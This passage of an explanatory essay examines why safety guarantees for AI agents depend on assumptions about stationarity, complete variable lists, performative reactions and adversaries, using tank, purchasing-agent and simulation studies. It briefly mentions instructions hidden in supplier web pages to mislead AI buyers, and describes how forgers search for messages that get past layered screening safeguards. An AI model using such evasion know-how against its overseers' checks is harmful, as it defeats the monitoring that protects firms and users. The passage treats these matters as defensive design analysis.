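Slow change can also make a poor model look good. Schoukens and Ljung point out that even a very simple linear model can often predict one step ahead if the measurements are frequent enough. While the 5-metre tank is filling, a forecast that the level won't change in the next second is never off by more than 5 centimetres. Over a minute, the same forecast can be off by 3 metres. A forecast that suppliers will charge tomorrow what they charged today will also be right on most days, but a long run of correct forecasts is poor evidence of how it will do on the day a supplier fails.

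### One error in a million, every minute

Some changes are too sudden to track, and a guarantee then depends on how rare they are. The first section gave the bound of Dalrymple and colleagues for such cases, (1 − ε)^n. Suppose a model takes one-minute steps and is wrong at each with a probability of at most one in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, and

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^525,600 ≈ 0.59.

Even if a policy is provably safe in the model, the guaranteed probability that it stays safe is therefore only about 59 per cent over a year of use and about half of one per cent over ten years. Raising the one-year figure to 99 per cent would require an ε of about one in 52 million.

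The bound multiplies the chances that the model is right at each step. This is valid if the chance of an error at the next step is at most ε, however long the model has been right. If we know only that each minute, taken by itself, carries a risk of one in a million, the safe procedure is to add the risks, which leaves 47 per cent. Both figures are lower limits, since a model can be wrong about something harmless.

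The value of ε has to be supported by data. If a model runs for n independent, equally risky steps without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 3/n. With one-minute steps, supporting a value of one in a million takes 3 million minutes without an error, or nearly six years. Supporting one in 52 million takes about 300 years, or a year's data from 300 identical plants.

None of this works if the rules may change, because the record measures the error rate only under the old rules. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. That record supports a low failure rate only in the same conditions, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. In the tank example from the first section, the contractor who connected a second supply pipe also changed the conditions. The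 model might have been right for six years, but its limit on the inflow was false from that day, and the six years of readings could not be used to estimate how likely that change was.

A plant manager does have other evidence, because contractors need permission to enter and engineers review changes to the pipework. New kinds of fraud appear without any such review. The firm could count how often its market has changed abruptly in the past, but the count would predict future changes only if they came at a steady rate, which is a further assumption of stationarity.

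Advanced AI makes the assumption harder to defend because it changes the environment it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and conclude that developers should assume the statistics will shift. An error rate measured before a system's release doesn't reflect any changes the system causes afterward.

### When the list of variables is incomplete

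In all these cases, the engineers at least knew which quantities to watch. An environment is open-ended if nobody can list its relevant variables, agents and possible events in advance.

The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice assigns probabilities to a given set of states. Savage restricted it to "small worlds", in which people can think through every relevant possibility beforehand. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) describes big worlds as those in which it is hard to form prior beliefs or even to construct the set of states. It then models a narrower problem, in which the states are known but there are too many for the decision maker's memory. It finds that ignoring some states can be the best policy in a big world but never in a small one. A larger memory would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help a decision maker who had left a relevant state out of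 the set.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness. In their example, based on an episode in 1920s Australia, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She lists two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. She has not thought of a third, that the moth will attack native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly.

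Some lists of variables may be impossible to complete, however carefully they are made. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that this is true of evolution. Physicists can state in advance all the conditions a system might be in, and they build that space from quantities that stay constant as the system moves, such as energy. Conservation laws therefore help determine which variables belong on the list. Evolution has no such fixed set. The swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth, developed from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. Its existence then made it possible for a worm or a bacterium to evolve to live only in swim bladders. In such a process, they write, "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

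This problem arises when new kinds of variable appear, not merely when the number of variables changes. In a gas that exchanges particles with its surroundings, the number of variables goes up and down, but physicists know what kinds of particle may arrive and how probable each number is. Likewise, another pallet of bearings in the purchasing agent's warehouse adds a variable of a familiar kind. Instructions hidden in a supplier's web page to mislead AI buyers are a new kind, which had no place in a model of purchasing before firms used such buyers. Still, Longo and colleagues argue from examples and from the role of symmetry in physics, and their subject is millions of years of evolution. A firm that buys parts for a year will meet far fewer new kinds of variable.

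People can expect surprises without knowing what they will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes several proposals for reasoning about them. Under one, reverse Bayesianism, a newly discovered possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If the conservationist had put the chances of success and failure at 60 and 40 per cent and now gives 10 per cent to the new possibility, the old figures become 54 and 36. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. In the moth example, evidence that the moth has broad tastes also bears on whether it will eat the cactus, so the ratio between success and failure may need to change.

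Another proposal is to reserve some probability for possibilities not yet on the list. This allows for an incomplete list but doesn't help much with a proof. A verifier can't check what an action would do in a state that nobody has described, so it has to count the whole reserve as possible failure. The ε in the bound is similar, since it is a single number that stands for all the model's errors.

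*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) formally models an agent whose list of known states grows each time it enters a new one. The analysis assumes a "homeland condition": with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state. A safety proof would need an assumption about how bad an unknown state can be, and the agent would need a way to identify disastrous states without entering them.

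A guarantee doesn't always need a full list of variables. The tank proof covers every cause of variation in the inflow, including causes nobody has thought of, because the pipe limits the inflow whatever the cause. An unlisted variable invalidates the proof only if it bypasses that limit, as the contractor's second pipe did. Device drivers, the programs through which a computer controls its hardware, benefit similarly from a fixed interface that everything must pass through. A self-driving car has no such interface. Its sensors register only part of its surroundings, and its designers don't know all the variables that matter. A model that let other vehicles do anything at all would always allow a crash. The designers can work out the weakest assumptions that would make the car safe and monitor whether they hold while it drives, but only for variables they know about and can measure.

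### Making an environment more like a plant

People who deploy an AI system can build such limits by restricting what it may do. Suppose the purchasing agent can pay only approved suppliers, at most £2,000 at a time and at most once a minute. When the day's total reaches a threshold, separate software suspends the agent's account, which can take up to 10 minutes. The payment that reaches the threshold can exceed it by up to £2,000, and ten more payments, worth up to £20,000, can go through before the suspension takes effect. A threshold of £28,000 therefore keeps the day's spending below £50,000, whatever the agent does and whatever messages it receives.

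This is the same argument as the tank proof, and it needs the same kind of independence. If the agent has permission to change the limit, or can get that permission, the protection is no more independent than the one on the vapour recovery unit.

The restrictions make the agent less useful. It can't buy from a new supplier when an approved one goes bankrupt, or pay a large deposit to secure scarce parts. Each permission the firm adds makes the agent more capable but also increases what the model has to cover.

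Restrictions also suit some goals better than others. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that bad things never happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually do. An agent that pays nobody will never overspend, but the production line will run out of parts. To prevent that, the firm can keep a reserve, although this ties up money and space. If the line uses 30 bearings a day and a replacement order takes at most 20 days to arrive, the firm has to reorder before its stock falls below 600. As with the tank, the calculation multiplies a rate by a delay. The firm can test how long a valve takes to close, but the delivery time depends on the supplier.

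## Theory: environments that react to predictions or oppose the system

Performativity, also called reflexivity, is the influence of a prediction, or of a deployed model, on the outcome it predicts. For example, a supplier who hears that a buyer has allowed 20 days for delivery may decide to use all 20, whereas predicting how long a valve will take to close doesn't change the time it takes. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that expectations can't influence the course of nature, but that a forecast about people can fail because it leads them to prevent what it predicted.

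The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that machines react to predictions too. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses his example of a fire-control system, the equipment that aims a gun. If the system predicts that the next shell will miss, it corrects the aim, which makes the prediction false. Something similar happens in a plant when a model predicts that a tank will overflow and an operator shuts the inlet.

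In the plant, though, the forecast fails but the model is still right, because it gives one water level for an open inlet and another for a closed one. The forecast affected the water through a valve, which the model already includes as an input. A forecast that people hear affects them through their beliefs and plans, and a model that leaves these out will be wrong as soon as someone publishes its results.

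### Morgenstern's argument and the reply

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern reasoned that an economy was too complex to show regular patterns, and that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". For example, if a trusted forecaster predicts a June shortage of bearings, buyers will order early and manufacturers will add shifts, so June may bring a glut.

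Morgenstern compared forecasters to Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Professor Moriarty, each of whom tries to guess what the other will do. If Moriarty can work out which railway station Holmes will choose, Holmes should choose another, but Moriarty can work that out too. Morgenstern thought this chain of guesses had no end, and that adding more people made it worse.

Antholz (2006), in *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, a history of how German economists have checked forecasts, quotes a Berlin institute that suggested in February 1928 that the business cycle might be calmer in the coming years. The Great Depression began the next year. The failed forecast appears to fit Morgenstern's view, but it is poor evidence for the second of his reasons, since nobody has shown that the forecast caused the slump.

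Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in a separate study of election forecasts. They accepted that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, and asked whether some forecast could be published and still come true.

Suppose a radio station forecasts the congestion on a road, from 0 for an empty road to 1 for a full one. Let p be the forecast and R(p) the congestion that follows once drivers have heard it, with

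R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

If the station forecasts an empty road, drivers crowd onto it and congestion reaches 0.9. If it forecasts 0.9, many drivers go another way and congestion is only 0.18. Drivers' reactions make both forecasts wrong. But a forecast of 0.5 produces congestion of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so it comes true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey *Performative Prediction* why such a forecast must exist whenever R is continuous (has no jumps). Congestion can't be below 0 or above 1, so the outcome is at least as high as the forecast when p is 0 and no higher than the forecast when p is 1. A continuous curve between those two points must meet the line where outcome and forecast are equal. For several linked quantities, the 1954 proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to more dimensions.

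If drivers respond discontinuously to a congestion forecast, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose they all take the road when the forecast is 0.5 or less, which makes congestion 0.9, and all avoid it when the forecast is higher, which makes congestion 0.1. No forecast then matches the congestion it produces. Real drivers have different tolerances for traffic, which smooths the response, but a single navigation app that redirects everyone at the same threshold could make it discontinuous again.

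The theorem also doesn't provide a way for the station to find the right number. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster must know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. If half the drivers ignore the radio and behave as though the road were empty, the response becomes 0.9 − 0.4p. The forecast of 0.5 now leads to congestion of 0.7, and the forecast that comes true is about 0.64.

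*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows a further limit in markets under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Morgenstern's claim that every such forecast must fail was too strong, but the theorem that refutes it assumes that the response to the forecast is continuous, and using the theorem in practice requires knowing that response.

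### Retraining a model on the reactions to it

A station that didn't know R could publish the congestion it measured the week before. If its first forecast were 0.9, it would measure 0.18, then 0.76, 0.30 and 0.66. Each week's figure is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the last and a fifth closer to it, so the forecasts gradually become correct.

This fails if drivers react more strongly, for example if R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, with congestion kept between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 would still come true, but a station that first forecast 0.6 would measure congestion of 0.38, then 0.64, and the swings would grow until the road was full one week and empty the next.

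Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this kind of correction succeeds for machine-learning models, which score many individuals at once. They write θ for the list of numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people know or feel the effects of that model. The rule that assigns a distribution to each model is the distribution map. It is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

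W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the first traffic example, θ is the forecast p. Raising it by 0.1 changes congestion by 0.08, so ε is 0.8. For a tank, ε is zero because its behaviour does not depend on anyone's forecast.

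Two more quantities, γ and β, describe the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The loss is γ-strongly convex if its slope in θ rises by at least γ for each unit increase in θ. It is β-smooth if that slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. For the squared error (y − p)², where y is the actual congestion, the slope is 2(p − y). It changes by 2 for each unit of change in p or y, so γ and β are both 2.

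Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged. After k rounds the remaining distance to it is at most

(εβ/γ)ᵏ × the starting distance.

With squared error, the limit on ε, γ/β, is 1. The first group of drivers has an ε of 0.8, so the station's error each week is at most 80 per cent of the previous week's. The second group has an ε of 1.2, which is over the limit. If any one of the conditions fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case where retraining never settles.

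A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. The following figures come from their biased-coin example, recast here as suppliers. Suppose established suppliers make 70 per cent of their deliveries on time and new ones 30 per cent. A firm then starts to publish scores. A good score brings a supplier more business and easier credit, which help it deliver, and a bad score does the opposite. If the model forecasts a rate of 0.5 + θ for established suppliers and 0.5 − θ for new ones, the actual rates become 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

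The firm first publishes a forecast of 70 per cent for the established suppliers, and they deliver on time 74 per cent of the time. It retrains and publishes 74 per cent, and the rate rises to 74.8. The process settles at 75 per cent (θ = 0.25), where forecast and outcome agree. However, the average squared error is smallest at θ = 1/3. That model forecasts on-time rates of 83 per cent for established suppliers and 17 per cent for new ones, but the actual rates are 77 and 23 per cent. The exaggerated forecasts widen the actual gap between the groups, which makes each delivery easier to predict and lowers the error from 0.188 under the stable model to 0.183. They also leave the new suppliers worse off than under the stable model.

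Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, in which a model fits the data as they are, and steering, in which it changes the data to make prediction easier. A developer who rewards a system only for low error after deployment rewards both. Retraining can settle on a model that is stable but bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, so that retraining converges, but to the model with the highest error.

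Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation based on credit records for 18,357 people. They let the simulated applicants alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. Although the records were real, a formula determined how each applicant would respond, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how sensitive real borrowers are.

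The theory also assumes that the distribution map stays fixed, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. The drivers may react to a forecast, but they must react in the same way every week. This is the stationarity assumption from the previous section, applied to people's reactions instead of their behaviour. But a supplier who learns from one round of scoring how to score well will react differently in the next. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that performative prediction assumes smooth responses instead of modelling what people want. This makes the mathematics more general, but someone still has to find the value of ε. The Lucas critique in economics is a related warning that people change their behaviour when policy rules change.

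### Accurate forecasts of a bad outcome

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved without assuming continuity that a forecaster can always efficiently find accurate predictions of social events, however people react to the predictions. In many cases, the data and computing needed are close to what the same task would take if nobody reacted. He also showed that these predictions can be nearly useless, because the proof's definition of "accurate" allows it.

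Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, p the forecast and y the outcome, with p and y between 0 and 1. The forecaster chooses a collection of tests in advance. Each test c gives every case a weight c(x, p), and the forecaster passes if

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ δ

for every test in the collection, where δ is a small tolerance. If the weight is always 1, the test checks only that forecasts and outcomes have the same overall average. A weight of 1 for large orders and 0 for the rest checks the average among large orders. Forecasts that pass a whole collection of such tests are multicalibrated.

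A forecaster can guarantee that her average forecast will be close to the average outcome, which is the simplest test, even if an opponent chooses every outcome after hearing the forecast. She keeps a running total of y − p, the outcome minus the forecast, and forecasts 1 when the total is zero or more and 0 when it is negative. A forecast of 1 can't raise the total and a forecast of 0 can't lower it, so the total always stays between −1 and 1. After 1,000 rounds, her average forecast is therefore within 0.001 of the average outcome, though her forecasts give the audience no information.

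Larger collections of tests rule out such crude forecasts, but the method is similar. At each round, the algorithm chooses a forecast that stops errors from building up on any test. After learning, it keeps all the forecasting rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case.

Choosing the forecast at random can make it right on average despite the jump in the traffic example. Suppose the station forecasts 0.5 on a randomly chosen half of days and 0.5001 on the rest. Everyone takes the road when the forecast is 0.5, so congestion is 0.9, and everyone avoids it when the forecast is 0.5001, so congestion is 0.1. Congestion averages 0.5, as forecast, although it is never 0.5 on any day, and no test whose weights vary smoothly with p can distinguish the two kinds of day.

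In Perdomo's example, an event either happens or doesn't, and its true probability depends on the forecast p. The true probability is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster who switches between 0.5 and numbers just above it passes every smooth test, but the event then happens about half the time and the average squared error is about 0.25, almost the worst possible. A forecast of 0 would have made the event happen only 1 per cent of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01.

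None of this limits harm, even when the forecasts are informative. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a jam, from people who do the same, such as savers in a bank run. If savers believe a forecast of calm, they leave their money in the bank and the forecast comes true. A forecast of a run also comes true if they believe it, but their withdrawals destroy the bank.

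A small average error can also hide large errors in rare cases. Suppose a forecaster learns from a million published forecasts and uses 100 tests with weights between −1 and 1. Perdomo's bound then guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, a δ of about 0.02. If one of the tests picks out requests to change a supplier's bank details, and these make up one message in a thousand, the guarantee limits the average error among them only to 0.02 divided by 0.001, or 20. Since no error can exceed 1, this is no limit at all on the messages that matter most. More data would help, but halving δ takes four times as many forecasts.

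The forecaster also has to publish the million forecasts and watch what happens, which is acceptable for traffic but not where a single bad forecast could ruin the firm. And Perdomo's result covers only cases where forecasts change outcomes, not cases where suppliers change x, for example by tidying up their records to get a better score.

### When someone is trying to make the safeguards fail

An adversary who picks each outcome after hearing the forecast can't make the forecasts inaccurate on average, but he can make every outcome a theft. The forecaster will then learn to predict thefts accurately, though preventing them takes a different kind of reasoning.

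Suppose the purchasing agent's firm has two safeguards against forged changes of bank details. A program screens each message, and an employee then reviews it. Each lets through one bad request in a thousand. If the two fail independently, they both fail on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of bad requests. A firm that received a thousand of them a year would expect to lose money once in a thousand years.

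Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that both safeguards fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails when the first has. If any message that fools the program also fools the employee, the latter chance is 1, and the joint failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A forger can raise it further by breaking into a supplier's real mailbox, copying its usual style, and putting his own telephone number in the signature so that a call to check reaches him. Such a message may get past both safeguards nearly every time, so the rate of loss then depends on how often someone tries.

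Plants can also have failures with a shared cause, as when the vapour recovery unit's control system and overfill protection failed together. Engineers can look for such causes and remove them, and nothing in the plant is searching for the ones they missed.

An opponent can also search for rare failures. Suppose only one wording in a million gets past the program, and a forger with a copy of it tries ten million different wordings at home. His chance of finding at least one that works is

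1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995,

and he can then use it against every firm that runs the same program. The figure of one in a million was correct for messages picked at random, but the forger doesn't pick at random. Researchers have run searches of this kind against strong programs for the board game Go.

Average-case reasoning weights each possible event by its probability, so an engineer needs data on how often events occur, and an opponent can make those data irrelevant. Worst-case reasoning ignores the probabilities and considers the most harmful event that could happen, which requires a list of what the opponent can't do. The proof that the 5-metre tank can't overflow uses worst-case reasoning. It would hold even if a saboteur controlled the inflow, as long as he couldn't widen the pipe, disable the level switch or jam the valve. The firm could get a similar guarantee by accepting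 new bank details only with a digital signature from the supplier, if it assumes that no forger can obtain the supplier's secret key or forge a signature without it.

Even against an opponent, a defender can rely on probabilities that come from its own random choices. If a firm audits every tenth invoice, a supplier who notices the pattern can cheat on the other nine without getting caught. If the firm instead rolls a ten-sided die to decide whether to audit each invoice, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching each false one, whatever the supplier knows about the method. A supplier who sends 20 false invoices then has an 88 per cent chance of getting caught at least once. Game theory answers the puzzle of Holmes and Moriarty in the same way. If Holmes chooses his station at random, Moriarty gains nothing by reconstructing his reasoning. Random audits deter fraud but don't rule it out, so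 a firm that can't survive one successful fraud needs a firmer limit.

### Emails to people who might do anything

Worst-case analysis can cover ordinary people as well as adversaries. Suppose a nondeterministic model of a person, like the earlier model of the tank's inflow, allows every action she could take. A proof based on that model stays sound however she reacts to forecasts, whether or not she is strategic, and even if her behaviour changes over time.

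Suppose the firm wants a guarantee that no email from its purchasing agent will lead to serious harm. The agent drafts a message to a supplier: "Thank you, the bearings arrived this morning." If the supplier may do anything in response, he may sabotage the next delivery, so the verifier has to reject this message and, for the same reason, every other one. Only an agent that sends no email is certain to meet the specification. If the specification covers harm from suppliers whatever the cause, even that agent fails, because a supplier who receives no email may also do anything.

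The guarantee is sound but useless, like the tank model when it allowed unlimited inflow. An engineer can restore the tank proof by measuring the pipe to find a limit on the inflow, but no comparable measurement limits what a person may do after reading an email.

The firm could settle for a narrower guarantee. A spending limit in the payment software still protects its bank balance, whatever emails the agent sends. But the limit doesn't prevent a supplier from stopping deliveries, an employee from acting on bad advice, or an email from harming someone else.

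To cover more than money, the firm has to assume that recipients won't do certain things. It might assume that suppliers ship goods only when they receive an order number issued by separate software. Thank-you notes, delivery queries and requests for quotes contain no such number, so the verifier can show that they will never cause an unwanted shipment. The firm can put the rule in its contracts and check it against past deliveries, but a new clerk at a supplier may still read "we'll probably need another 500" as an order and ship the goods.

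Negotiation requires stronger assumptions. A supplier might respond to a low offer by accepting, refusing or suggesting another price, all of which are acceptable to the firm. But the offer might also offend the supplier, who could then put the firm's orders at the back of the queue, which could stop the production line. The verifier will reject low offers if the model includes this possibility. If the model excludes it, the verifier will accept them, but the proof then depends on an assumption about how suppliers react to low offers. Researchers disagree about whether useful guarantees require models of human psychology, but this assumption is at least a small part of such a model.

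The firm could replace some of these exclusions with probabilities. If only one negotiating email in 10,000 caused serious trouble, an agent that sends 500 a day would cause it about once every 20 days, so the firm would need either a much lower rate or a way to limit the damage each time. It would also have to estimate the rate from past correspondence, most of which human buyers wrote. But suppliers who know that they are dealing with a machine may be less easily offended, or more willing to try to take advantage of it.

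An assumption can also become false because the firm relies on it. Suppose past records show that invoices for less than £200 are nearly always correct, so the firm lets the agent pay them without checks. A supplier who notices this can add a £190 handling charge to every order. The records were accurate, but the new rule gave the supplier a reason to change how it bills. The cap of £50,000 a day would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how suppliers behave, but the extra charges could stay below it for years.

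## Controlled experiments on physical systems, people and opponents

If the theory is right, a model should do better when it can rely on a conservation law, worse when it has to represent people, and worst against someone who is looking for its mistakes. Experimenters can test each prediction separately by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed.

### Process models with and without balances

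Engineers have compared neural networks with and without balance equations since the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *Process Modeling using Structured Neural Networks*, combined the two. The approach suits a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which microbes grow while operators gradually add nutrients. If X is the concentration of microbes, V the volume of liquid and F the feed rate, the balance is

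dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X.

The first term is growth and the second is dilution by the incoming feed. The growth rate μ is hard to measure or derive, so a neural network estimates it while the rest of the equation stays as it is. Psichogios and Ungar compared this kind of hybrid with ordinary black-box networks, which learn everything from data. The hybrid was much more accurate, both for conditions within the range of its training data and for conditions outside it.

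The equation helps explain the result. Suppose the vessel holds 10 litres with 5 grams of microbes per litre, and the feed never exceeded 1 litre an hour in the training data. Dilution then lowered the concentration by at most 0.5 grams per litre each hour. If operators raise the feed to 3 litres an hour, the hybrid's dilution term gives 1.5 grams per litre each hour, which is correct even though the training data included no feed rate that high. A black-box network has to extrapolate the effect of dilution from lower feed rates. But the extra feed also changes the nutrient level, on which μ depends, so the hybrid has to extrapolate μ.

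The 2026 polymer reactor experiment described earlier showed the same pattern with modern networks. The networks without balance equations were trained on little data, which is when a known equation helps most. With enough data from every feed rate, a black-box network could learn the dilution term.

### Floods and badly measured rain

Hydrologists have far more data than most reactor engineers, but their measurements are poorer. A catchment, the land that drains into a river, resembles a tank. Rain comes in, and water leaves through the river, evaporation and seepage into the ground. Many hydrologists predict river flow with an LSTM, a neural network that updates its memory at each time step.

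*MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced a version of the LSTM whose memory cells conserve mass, so the model must account for all the recorded rain. It predicted flow better than any other mass-conserving hydrology model in the comparison, but slightly worse than the plain LSTM. On the highest 2 per cent of flows in each catchment, it beat every other model, including the plain LSTM (p = 0.025). Its memory also had a physical meaning, since the total water in some cells tracked an established model's estimate of the snow on the ground, with a correlation of at least 0.8.

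The mass-constrained network lost its advantage on floods in a harder test. In 2022, Frame and colleagues kept extreme floods out of the training data and then tested both networks on them. Both remained fairly accurate, but the mass constraint made the predictions worse.

Water is conserved in a flood as in a tank, so the likely explanation is error in the rainfall measurements. Suppose a storm drops 100 millimetres of rain on a catchment of 100 square kilometres, which is 10 million cubic metres of water. Most of the gauges are in the valleys and more rain fell on the hills, so the gauges record an average of 80 millimetres, and the network's input is only 8 million cubic metres. The ground is already soaked, and 9 million reach the river. A network that conserves mass can't predict 9 million from an input of 8 million unless it has water stored from earlier storms. A plain network can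 learn from past floods that this river carries more water than the gauges record, and raise its forecast.

Extra meters could expose a faulty reading at the split pipe. A catchment has no meters for evaporation or groundwater, so an error in the rainfall data looks the same as an error in either of those. Some hydrologists now let their models depart from strict conservation of mass. For example, the mass-conserving network in *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) includes a "mass-relaxation" gate.

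A conservation law therefore helps a model most when someone measures what crosses the system's boundary, as engineers do in a plant.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In these experiments, people supplied the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could find the law by itself under ideal conditions. They simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws, with no measurement noise apart from rounding, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 10 million sequences of positions. On solar systems outside the training data, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they left less than 0.01% of the variance unexplained.

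The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force and let it predict the rest. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When the researchers did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

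That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because the other model was given the planet's mass. Light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a sun, so a planet's positions carry hardly any information about its mass. In Kalman's terms, the mass is close to unobservable. But a network that had learned gravity and lacked only the planet's mass should still have produced a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

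The network seems to have learned little more than its task required. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently still had the correct legal next moves. They also cite work from 2023 in which researchers built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network, which then recovered his law of gravitation from orbits.

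This matters for a world model because a safety specification often concerns something other than the quantity the model learned to predict. A network trained on a tank's records might forecast the level almost perfectly as long as the controller is working, but its score would be weak evidence that it can predict what happens when the valve jams.

### Simulating a thousand people

Nobody has a law of human behaviour to build into a network, so the usual substitute is to ask a large language model to imitate particular people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this idea. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered a personality questionnaire and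 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the measures. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript, told it to answer as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own.

The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, the simulations did not get 85 per cent of the answers right. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers normalised the result, dividing the simulations' accuracy by the participants' own consistency after two weeks. In the revised version, which uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their survey answers. The simulations based on interviews matched 69.4 per cent,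 and 69.4/79.5 is about 87 per cent. The same division gives these figures for the other methods:

| How the answers were predicted | Answers right | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Language model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

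Predicting the most common answer for everyone, with no information about individuals, gets a normalised score of 75 per cent. Adding each person's age, sex, race and politics raises the score by about one point. Adding the interview raises it by eleven more, to 87 per cent, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the final score alone suggests.

The simulations did worse in the economic games, where participants made decisions such as how much money to entrust to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28, and participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to whatever choice earned the most money. A supplier's decision whether to honour a price is more like these games than like a survey.

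The simulated population was also too uniform. Even with the richest data, the standard deviation of its survey answers was only 87 per cent of the real one. If an attitude follows a normal curve, people more than three standard deviations above the average would then be about a fifth as common in the simulation as in reality. With demographics alone, the standard deviation was 70 per cent of the real one, and such people would be about 150 times too rare. A firm that wants to know whether any recipient of an email might do something drastic is asking about these rare people.

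In the psychology experiments, the simulations with the most information ranked the five effects almost correctly (a correlation of 0.92) but exaggerated their size by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study from such a simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

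Predictions about groups can still be useful. A system described in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted how survey answers differ between groups of Europeans. It got the direction of the difference right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. A firm could use such results to choose the wording of a letter to all its customers, but not to prove what any one customer will do.

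### Customers who are too easy to serve

A survey respondent answers fixed questions, whereas a customer or supplier reacts to what an agent has just written. Developers now test agents, and sometimes train them, on simulated users that also react. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well simulated users can replace people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. A simulated customer normally gets a short description of what to ask for. The researchers had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer using the same 165 descriptions, and kept the agent the same so that only the customer changed.

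The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would have expected about 22 failures per 100 conversations, but would have seen about 36 with people.

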